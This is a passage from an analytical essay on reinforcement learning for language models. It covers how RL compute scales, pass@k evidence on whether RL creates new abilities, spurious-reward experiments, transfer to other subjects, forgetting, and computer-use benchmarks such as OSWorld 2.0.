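Ord acknowledges that the amount of information is a poor guide to its value. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of what is on the internet, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is of little use. Partial credit can also provide more than one bit per rollout, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few bits.

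He suspects that the shortage of information limits the range of a model's skills more than how good it gets at each one. On this view, RL can make a model excellent at the tasks it practises but won't produce the many unplanned abilities that came with larger pretraining runs.

A constant disadvantage from the lack of information can't explain the shallow line in the o1 graph. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same gain, its curve on a logarithmic scale would move to the right and keep the same slope. A reader whom Ord addresses as Jacob made this point in the discussion of *How well does RL scale*. A lower slope requires RL to become less efficient as training goes on.

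Rollouts that lengthen during training could have this effect. Ord notes that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rollouts grew steadily from about 500 to 9,000 tokens over some 8,000 steps. When each step uses steadily more compute, total compute grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times as much compute allows only 10 times as many steps. If the gain depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, the slope against compute is half what it would be with rollouts of constant length. That matches the difference in the o1 graphs, though Ord warns that the calculation rests on some large assumptions.

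This explanation is more encouraging for RL than a fixed law would be, because developers can control length. Jacob says training on too few problems may also have lowered the slope, since compute was cheaper to increase than the supply of tasks. He guesses that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold steps as pretraining, compared with Ord's 3. Matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would then take a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in RL compute instead of a millionfold one. That is still a large increase, but the estimates differ too much to rely heavily on the millionfold figure.

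### When tenfold increases have to stop

RL compute grew about tenfold from o1 to o3, in a matter of months. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argued that this pace could not last. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that reasoning training cost about $1 million per model, which suggests a starting point of roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest pretraining runs used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about 200 times as much. If RL compute grew tenfold every four months, it would reach that level in about nine months.

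After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, which Epoch AI estimated was growing about fourfold a year. TechRepublic reported the forecast under the headline *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst*, but the forecast was only that progress might slow, and it allowed for rapid improvement in training methods.

The change in growth would be large:

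| Growth of RL compute | Factor per year | Doublings per year | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every 3 months | 10,000 | 13.3 | 3 months |
| Tenfold every 5 months | 251 | 8.0 | 5 months |
| Fivefold a year | 5 | 2.3 | 17 months |
| Fourfold a year | 4 | 2.0 | 20 months |

On the straight part of the curve, each doubling of RL compute adds about the same number of points. If nothing else changed, the yearly gain from extra RL compute would therefore fall to between 15% and 29% of its earlier size. At o1's rate of about 5 points per doubling, RL would add 10 to 12 points a year on a test like the AIME, down from at least 40.

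Fourfold yearly growth in compute is realistic for now. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Compute grows somewhat faster than spending when chips get cheaper for the same performance.

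Even that pace may not last. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that the top companies' compute has been growing faster than the world's total supply because they have been taking a larger share of it. Within a few years they may hold so much of the supply that their compute can grow only as fast as the industry builds chips and data centres. Growth in RL compute would then have to slow too, unless developers took compute from pretraining or from serving customers.

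### RL's share of compute since then

At first, RL used very little compute compared with pretraining. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate that the RL phase of DeepSeek-R1 cost about $1 million, when leading companies were often spending tens of millions on pretraining a single model.

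The strongest sign that RL compute was rising rapidly came in July 2025, when a chart in xAI's launch video for Grok 4 suggested that the company had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. A few months later, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. If the chart is accurate, then within about two months of Epoch AI's forecast, at least one company could no longer scale up RL much further without greatly increasing its total training compute.

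The evidence for OpenAI is indirect. Kourabi and Patel say that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains came entirely from RL and other work after pretraining. If they are right, RL must have made up a growing share of OpenAI's training compute, but they give no figures for that share.

*Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the marketing company Digital Applied, claims that leading developers now use more compute after pretraining than in it. Its best example is Cursor's coding model Composer 1.5, which reportedly used more compute for RL than its base model had used for pretraining. But one specialised coding model is weak evidence about general models. The post also cites DeepSeek-R1, although RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used only a few per cent as much compute as pretraining. For Olmo 3 Think, everything after the first fine-tuning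 took only 8% of GPU-hours.

RL's share of training compute also depends on whether one counts FLOP or money. Models spend much of RL training generating rollouts one token at a time, which leaves chips partly idle. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that RL uses 5% to 20% of a chip's maximum speed and pretraining 15% to 35%. At the midpoints of these ranges, a FLOP of RL costs twice as much as a FLOP of pretraining. A company that used equal FLOP for both would spend two thirds of the money on RL.

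By September 2026, 16 months after Epoch AI's forecast, overall progress had not visibly slowed. GPT-6 Astra's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was almost exactly on the trend since 2024. That doesn't refute the forecast, which was about the growth of RL compute. Some companies may still have been able to increase RL compute cheaply, and better recipes or pretraining may have made up for its slower growth. Kourabi and Patel, for instance, say OpenAI has fixed the problems that held back its pretraining. Outsiders can't separate these explanations until a leading company publishes how much compute it uses for each stage.

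## New abilities or better use of old ones

RL raises the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. It may do this by teaching the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or by making it more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. If RL only improves reliability, pretraining sets the limit on what the finished model can do, and a developer short of text can't use more RL to get past that limit.

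GRPO could give a model new abilities as well as improve its use of old ones. It reinforces the model's own successful rollouts, so a single update can only strengthen something the model has just written. Over thousands of updates, though, the model may change a great deal.

### How pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls

Suppose a test has two problems. Before RL, a model solves problem A on 1% of its attempts and problem B on 50%. After RL, it never solves A and solves B 95% of the time. Its pass@1 has risen from 25.5% to 47.5%.

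With 256 attempts, the original model has a 92% chance of solving A (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) and is almost certain to solve B. Its pass@256 is therefore about 96%, while the trained model's can't exceed 50%.

| Attempts per problem | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 57.4% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 73.7% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 50.0% |

The trained model is ahead up to the fourth attempt and behind from the fifth. Training can cause this without penalising right answers to A. The model solves A too rarely to learn much from it, while training on problems like B makes the methods that work there more common on all problems. If A needs a different method, the model may stop trying it.

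Researchers call a model's pass@k at a large k its coverage. In this example, RL nearly doubled the model's accuracy and halved its coverage.

### Base models ahead after many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). For mathematics, they compared base models (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) with versions that other researchers had trained by GRPO on school and competition problems. They gave each model up to 1,024 attempts per problem on six tests. They made similar comparisons for programming and for mathematics problems with pictures.

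The trained model scored higher than its base model in all three areas when each had one attempt, but the base model overtook it as the number of attempts increased. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a trained model that led by nearly 30 points at one attempt still fell behind.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

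| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After the first 150 steps, coverage fell faster than accuracy rose.

The lists of solved problems also fit the view that RL adds reliability but no new abilities. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the original model solved all but one of those.

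A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it got right. The trained model produced one for 23 of 25. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the base model's wider coverage there.

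Yue and colleagues explain the result by comparing language models with programs that learn games such as Go by RL and can keep improving with no obvious limit. A language model has a far larger set of possible outputs and starts with patterns learned in pretraining. Those patterns make early successes possible, but an attempt that departs from them is usually nonsense and receives no reward. Training therefore tends to keep the model close to what it already does.

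By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. A stronger teacher model can supply methods that the student would not have found.

RL did not always reduce coverage, even in this study. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms on MATH-500, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). Those margins are tiny, but RL raised accuracy on that test by about 40 points without reducing coverage. The training runs were short and the models small by commercial standards, and the researchers leave open whether much more RL would eventually let a model surpass its base.

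### Random rewards that improved a model

Two months later, a stranger result seemed to support the same view. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, with rewards that carried little or no information about the right answer. It started at 49.4% on MATH-500:

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
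| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Putting the answer in the requested format | 13.8 points |

Random rewards can't teach a model mathematics, so the model must already have been able to do much better than it did. Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to its use of Python. Before training, 65% of the model's answers worked through the problem in Python code, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training raised the share of answers with code to over 90%, even when the rewards were useless.

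The shift toward code can't be the whole explanation. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, raising the share of code from 65% to 90% would have lifted total accuracy from 49.4% to only 57.6%. Even a model that always wrote code would have reached only 60.9%, while the model rewarded by coin toss reached 70.8%.

The first version of the paper left open how random rewards can change a model in a consistent direction. The revised version of February 2026 points to the clipping in GRPO, which restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. Random pushes up and down therefore don't quite cancel out, and they favour what the model already tends to do, which happened to be useful in Qwen2.5-Math.

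Other researchers suspected that the model had already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to data contamination, meaning test questions in the training text. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular layers of the network and argues that training switches the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studied random rewards on data presumed to be absent from Qwen2.5-Math's training, and found that the clipped updates mainly changed the model's entropy.

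The 2025 AIME is a useful check for contamination because its questions are newer than all the models' training data. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on it, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This is consistent with contamination causing part of the gain on MATH-500, but habits such as writing code may also help less on harder problems.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add that some of the starting scores were too low. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat the original model when that model is given a better prompt, which requires no training. Shao and colleagues themselves found Qwen2.5-Math-7B very sensitive to its prompt.

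Useless rewards nearly always failed to help Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. The finding therefore applies mostly to Qwen, and according to the revised paper, large gains on Qwen models need not reflect genuine improvements in capability. The OLMo models improved significantly only with correct rewards, so the finding doesn't show that correct rewards teach nothing. But it weakens the evidence from many open experiments that used only Qwen models, and most of the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested were also Qwen models.

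### Longer training and combined skills

Two papers dispute the pessimistic reading. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that prolonged RL widens coverage. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the large gains generally come on tasks where the base model's coverage is low. Ordinary mathematics tests leave little room for such gains because a base model given hundreds of attempts already solves most of the problems.

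The other line of research is about whether a model can build a new skill out of old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used invented functions that change a string of letters, so the model could not have seen the problems in its training text. For illustration, let f reverse a string and g double every letter. A model that knows both can turn "abc" into "cba" or into "aabbcc". The test is whether it can apply g to the result of f and get "ccbbaa".

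The model first learned the individual functions by ordinary next-token training. RL on single functions made it excellent at those but did not teach it to combine them. After RL on simple combinations, the model could handle pairs it had never practised and chains of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

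This is good evidence that RL can add new abilities, because the comparison holds the data fixed. Yuan and colleagues argue that base models catch up at large k only on tasks where they already do well. Their experiment also shows a limit, since RL taught the model to combine functions but did not teach it the functions themselves.

Other experiments had more mixed results. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models by RL on separate mathematical skills, leaving out any problem that needed two together. The models often got more than 69% of the single-skill problems right but mostly failed when a problem required both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that called for a new kind of strategy. The failure to combine skills agrees with Yuan and colleagues' finding that practice on single skills is not enough. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*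 (2026) likewise finds that training on combined tasks improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills less reliably improves performance on combined tasks.

*Select and Improve* (2026) contradicts Yuan and colleagues more directly. Its problems are chains of small calculations, each using the result of the one before. RL on chains of three to five calculations worked well if the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model had all the separate skills.

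The two results may differ because the starting models differ in how often they combine skills by chance. RL needs at least an occasional success, and a model that never chains two steps together never earns a reward for doing so. If this explanation is right, RL can greatly extend a rare ability, but developers must first make sure the model has it.

### Wider on some tasks, narrower on others

The most detailed comparison so far dates from October 2026. Cheng and colleagues, a group at Berkeley, used two starting models: Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model, and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that already follows instructions. They trained both by GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems. The runs lasted 200 steps, with 16 rollouts for each of 512 problems per step, or about 1.6 million rollouts in all. They then gave each model 1,024 attempts at every problem in six tests:

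| Test | Qwen pass@1 | Qwen pass@1024 | Gemma pass@1 | Gemma pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0 → 87.1% | 97.8 → 96.6% | 81.3 → 82.7% | 94.8 → 94.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5% | 90.0 → 83.3% | 24.4 → 27.8% | 80.0 → 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0% | 76.7 → 83.3% | 18.1 → 20.5% | 66.7 → 60.0% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 → 25.8% | 63.1 → 63.7% | 23.3 → 21.2% | 55.7 → 54.9% |
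| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.7 → 46.0% | 100 → 97.5% | 39.0 → 38.6% | 97.0 → 97.5% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8 → 9.9% | 34 → 51% | 9.1 → 7.3% | 16 → 30% |

On mathematics, accuracy usually rose and coverage fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, in which the model has to plan how to move coloured boxes to their targets, coverage rose from 34% to 51% for Qwen and nearly doubled for Gemma, although neither model had trained on planning.

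Some of these changes are too small to mean much. Each AIME has 30 problems, and Qwen's coverage changed on only two of them in each year. In 2024, the base model solved one of the two problems three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once, while the trained model solved neither. In 2025, the trained model solved one problem 24 times and another once, while the base model solved neither. Cheng and colleagues calculate that when two problems change, chance alone would favor the same model on both half the time.

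The changes are much larger on some individual problems. On one BoxNet problem, Gemma failed all 1,024 attempts before training and succeeded on 749 afterwards. Its success rate was almost certainly below 0.3% before training, and RL raised it to 73%. In one pair of answers, the original model's plan delivered only the red box, while the trained model's plan delivered all three boxes and included an intermediate move that the task required.

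Losses can be just as large. Cheng and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen on the same mathematics plus 5,000 programming problems. One CodeContests problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The original model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts. At least one of those solutions sorted the numbers first, which is fast. After training, every program the model wrote for the problem ran out of time.

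Training on programming raised this version's pass@1 from 19.7% to 31.6% but narrowed its coverage of programming problems. It could no longer solve 22 problems that the original model could, and it solved only 12 new ones. The same training widened its coverage in planning, which reached 67% on BoxNet.

Accuracy can also fall while coverage rises, as it did for Gemma on BoxNet. After training, Gemma gave 2,819 fewer correct answers on the 16 problems it could solve both before and after, and only 1,011 more on 14 newly solved ones.

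### Fewer strategies, including some that look new

Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's solutions before and after the mathematics training. They took 240 questions, with 16 answers from each version. A language model described the strategy behind each answer and grouped answers that used the same one, without being told which version had written them. Another model checked the labels.

The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. On one programming question, the base model's 16 answers used three different methods, while all 16 of the trained model's answers used the same one. But 487 of the trained model's 3,840 answers (12.7%) used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On another question, the base model always compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used a faster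 search.

Sixteen answers are too few to show that the base model never uses these strategies, although they look new. A strategy it uses in 5% of answers has a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) of not appearing in any of the 16, and one it uses in 1% has an 85% chance.

Suppose, for example, that a model uses one strategy for 80% of its answers and four others for 5% each. Sixteen answers would contain 3.24 strategies on average, the same number as in the experiment. In a second 16 answers from the same model, with no training in between, about 8.8% would use a strategy missing from the first batch (4 × 0.05 × 0.44). The 12.7% figure should therefore be compared with the result for a second batch from the base model, which Cheng and colleagues don't report.

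They offer a mathematical model in which RL creates nothing new. A simulated solver first picks a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out. Training favours the strategies that worked on the training problems, and in the limiting case the solver uses only those, in their original proportions. If every valid strategy leads to the right answer, the solver's success rate on a new problem becomes

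(original probability of strategies that are both favoured and valid) / (original probability of all favoured strategies)

Suppose that before training, the solver picks strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and only C works on a given problem. If training eliminates A and keeps the ratio of B to C the same, the success rate rises from 20% to 40% (0.2/0.5), but if it eliminates C, the rate falls to zero.

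So coverage can grow or shrink even if the list of strategies never changes. Which happens depends on the training problems, the test and the strategies the starting model tends to use, which fits the mixed results. Wider coverage therefore doesn't prove that RL invented a strategy. But this argument assumes that the list is fixed, so it can't show that RL never invents one.

### Gains and losses outside mathematics

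The same reasoning applies to other kinds of task. Cheng and colleagues tested the models trained only on mathematics on 14 tests of other subjects. Qwen improved on eight and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. A selection of the scores:

| Test | Qwen before → after | Gemma before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
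| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling other software) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |
| WildGuardTest (safety) | 74.0 → 66.3 | 77.1 → 75.9 |

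The two models were trained on the same problems, but their performance often changed in opposite directions. Both got worse at following instructions, at spotting false answers and on safety, though Gemma only slightly.

Some changes in test scores don't reflect a change in ability. In one ToolUse example, the trained Qwen model called the software correctly but then invented further exchanges and repeated the call, so it failed the test. The huge rise on CoQA from mathematics practice alone probably also reflects how the model presents its answers more than how well it reads.

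Imitation raised Qwen's mathematics scores more than RL did, but it did more damage on other tests. Qwen scored 63.0% on the 2024 AIME after fine-tuning on 40,000 solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, compared with 33.1% after RL in the same set of tests. But it got worse on ten of the 14 other tests, and Gemma, trained on the same solutions, got worse on all 14. Both scored zero on HaluEval, where every answer is yes or no. Random guessing would score higher, so the models had probably stopped answering in the required form.

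Cheng and colleagues suggest that RL does less damage than imitation because it strengthens every strategy that works, not just the ones in the examples. The examples came from a Qwen model, which may be why they suited Qwen better than Gemma.

### Whether pass@k is the right test

A large k is useful because it separates whether a model can solve a problem at all from how reliably it does so. It also reflects performance in uses such as formal proof, where a program can pick out one correct attempt among many. In other uses, pass@1 is closer to what a user gets.

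As k grows, though, guessing becomes a serious problem. A blind guesser on the AIME, which has 1,000 possible answers, would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. On GPQA, which has four options per question, the figure would reach 99% in 16 attempts. The base Qwen model's perfect coverage of GPQA is therefore almost no evidence that it knows science. Yue and colleagues dealt with this by reading solutions, but only for small samples. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) in which the comparison between base and trained models could change when both the reasoning and the answer had to be correct. Guessing is much less of a problem on programming tests, because a program rarely passes them by luck.

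No value of k lets pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, separate problems a model rarely solves from problems it never solves. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with enough attempts it would write any solution. If RL raises the success rate on a problem from 0.01% to 1%, pass@256 rises from 2.5% to 92%, and the ability looks new. But given 100,000 attempts, the model would almost certainly have solved the problem before RL too.

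The distinction is even harder to draw for long solutions. If a model gets each step of a ten-step solution right 20% of the time, it will complete all ten about once in ten million attempts (0.2¹⁰). If RL raises each step to 90%, the model will complete the solution 35% of the time. RL has only made old abilities more reliable, yet the model now solves a problem that it would never have solved in practice. This is close to what Yuan and colleagues observed with combined functions, and it suggests that the two sides of the dispute are partly describing the same process.

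Pass@k at large k can therefore fairly test whether training has made a model's answers less varied, but it is a poor test of whether an ability is new. Tasks with invented rules are better for that because researchers control what the model knew beforehand. Success rates on individual problems are also more informative than averages. For example, Gemma's jump from 0 to 749 successes on one BoxNet problem can't be a lucky guess, whether or not it counts as a new ability.

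### What this means for the ceiling

Even if RL only makes a model more reliable, it could still help a lot. In Yue and colleagues' longest run, the trained Qwen2.5-7B solved 28.3% of the held-out olympiad problems in one attempt, while its base model solved 69.1% when given 256 attempts. If RL could make the model reliably solve all of those problems in one attempt, its score would more than double, but none of the six algorithms they tried came close. Once RL had achieved this, further progress would need a better base model or a stronger teacher to imitate, so slower growth in training text would eventually hold RL back as well.

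If RL can also combine skills into new ones, the limit on what a model can learn depends more on the training tasks. A developer would need problems that reward combining skills and that get harder gradually enough for the model to sometimes succeed. The developer would also need to keep the model's strategies from narrowing during training, for example by using more rollouts per problem. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of rollouts from 8 to 32, coverage improved slightly, but the base model's coverage was still higher in the end. Pretraining would still have to supply the basic skills.

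The experiments suggest that RL mostly redistributes effort among things a model can already do, but sometimes makes a very rare success common enough to count as a new ability in practice. These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most runs lasted a few hundred steps. Microsoft AI ran RL for thousands of steps on more than 5 million problems, but nobody has published a comparison of coverage before and after training on that scale.

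Results from the largest models show that such limits can rise. Epoch AI had expected GPT-5 to level off below half of the FrontierMath benchmark, but GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly all of its hardest part. OpenAI also improved its pretraining between the two models, so RL may have been only part of the reason.

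## How far the gains carry over to other kinds of work

Most work is harder to check than mathematics or programming, takes longer, or is unlike the tasks used in training. Pretraining on more text used to improve models at nearly everything. Reinforcement learning could replace it only if practice on checkable problems also made models better at work such as drafting contracts or analysing laboratory data.

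### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned by GRPO, with a reward for correct answers. Another learned by supervised fine-tuning on solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, after the researchers had discarded solutions with wrong answers. They then tested both on other subjects:

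| Test | Base model | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
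| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

RL raised all ten scores, while imitation lowered six of them. Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 existing open models and found the same advantage for RL, though those models differ in many other ways.

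A transferability index summarises the results by dividing the average percentage gain on a group of other tests by the average percentage gain on mathematics tests. The RL model scores about 80 on tests that need reasoning and 29 on tests that need little. But these values depend heavily on ACPBench and CoQA, where the base model started so low that even a small improvement is a large percentage gain. Without those two tests, the index falls to about 15 and 5.

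Much of the gain on ACPBench probably comes from the test set-up, since Cheng and colleagues measured 54.3% for the same base model before any training. They also found that RL on mathematics made this model worse on IFEval and HaluEval, where Huan and colleagues found small gains. Both studies found clear improvements in science and programming, so the benefit seems reliable in subjects that need similar reasoning but uncertain in others.

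### A familiar task with a new rule

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, changed one rule of a card game between training and testing. The model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With two kings, a three and an ace, 10 + 10 + 3 + 1 works under the first rule, but the second requires a different solution, such as 13 + 13 − 3 + 1. The prompt always stated the current rule.

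Their other task was to follow directions through city streets. The model practised with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". Each task had a version in text and a version with images:

| Task under the new rule | Before | After RL | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
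| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The card figures are the share of games solved, and the navigation figures are the share of individual steps the model got right. After imitation training, the model got almost every navigation step wrong, probably because it kept answering with compass directions. RL improved the results in all four cases, though the model still failed at least 85% of the card games.

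Changing the king's value in a card game is a much smaller shift than moving from mathematics to law. RL also didn't produce this result alone. Chu and colleagues first gave the model, Llama 3.2 Vision with 11 billion parameters, some supervised fine-tuning, which they found necessary to stabilise the format of its answers.

The examples a model imitates may matter as much as the training method. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) studies models that handle both images and text, and proposes filtering the data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to narrow the gap in generalization between SFT and RL. It also notes that small models can reason better after imitating a stronger model than after RL.

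### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Imitation often damages abilities that the model already had. The leading explanation is that it changes the model's behaviour more than the new task requires. Researchers measure the change by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of the model's outputs before and after training:

KL = Σ p_new × ln(p_new / p_old)

Suppose a model answers a new kind of question by method A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and only B and C work. RL makes the model drop A. In the ideal case it keeps the ratio of B to C, so the model uses B 75% of the time and C 25%, and the divergence is 0.92. If the model instead imitates examples that all use C, it learns to use C every time, and the divergence is 2.30. Both models always answer correctly, but the second has changed far more.

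Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that a model forgets more of its old abilities the further its outputs on the new task diverge from the original model's. Among the many ways to solve the task, RL tends towards the ones closest to the original model. They confirmed this in experiments with language models and robot-control models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that this divergence accounts for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96) across several kinds of RL and fine-tuning.

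RL has this tendency because it trains on text that the model has just written and was therefore fairly likely to write. Fine-tuning examples come from elsewhere and may be very unlike the model's own output. If this is the cause, examples that resemble the model's own answers should do much less damage.

The theory explains why a model keeps its old abilities, but not why training on mathematics would make it better at medicine. Cheng and colleagues' results for Gemma showed that RL doesn't prevent all losses of old abilities.

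### Computer use

In computer use, a model operates ordinary programs through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Software can often check the result, such as whether a form reached the right office. Progress has still been slower than in programming, partly because real websites don't allow thousands of practice attempts. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel adds that good visual material is much scarcer in pretraining, and that video quickly fills the context window, the amount of material a model can take in at once.

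Computer use looks nearly solved on the short tasks in the original OSWorld benchmark, which take a person about two minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a checked version of it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, has 108 longer tasks, with a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the model has to file an expense claim, which involves finding the right amount among messy receipts, tracing the order through email and a bank account, reacting to a message that arrives halfway through, and asking the user about an inconsistency.

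Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints met, weighted by importance, and a task counts as fully completed only if every checkpoint passes. The results below come from XLANG Lab, from Anthropic and from the tracking site Steel.dev:

| Model | Tested by | Completed in full | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | 20.6% | 54.8% |
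| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | – | 69.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | – | 72.6% |

Small differences between these scores mean little. Claude Opus 5 scored eight points higher in Anthropic's test than in the one by Snorkel AI, a company that helped build the benchmark. Anthropic used a later release of the tasks and corrected some of them. The scores for Astra and Argon cover only the tasks that run offline.

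Partial scores make the models look more useful than they are. Claude Fable 5.1 left 58% of the tasks unfinished but still earned about 62% of the credit on those tasks, on average. An expense claim with the right receipts and the wrong amount gets partial credit, but somebody has to find and fix the mistake.

Performance on computer tasks lags far behind performance on programming. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, but the newer Opus 4.8 fully completed only a fifth of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, most of which are far shorter. The comparison is rough, because OSWorld 2.0 counts a task as fully completed only if every checkpoint passes, and METR's estimate is very uncertain.

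According to *OSWorld 2.0*, models usually handle single actions well but lose track of the overall task. They forget constraints, miss new messages, guess instead of asking the user, and don't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their budget on finding and repairing their own errors. RL made this kind of self-correction common in mathematics, but it has apparently not carried over well to long computer tasks. More steps don't necessarily help, since GPT-5.5 completed 13% of the tasks whether it had 150 steps or 500.

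*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses language models to judge each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld, and some of the tested models still made basic errors with mouse clicks.

### Law, science and writing

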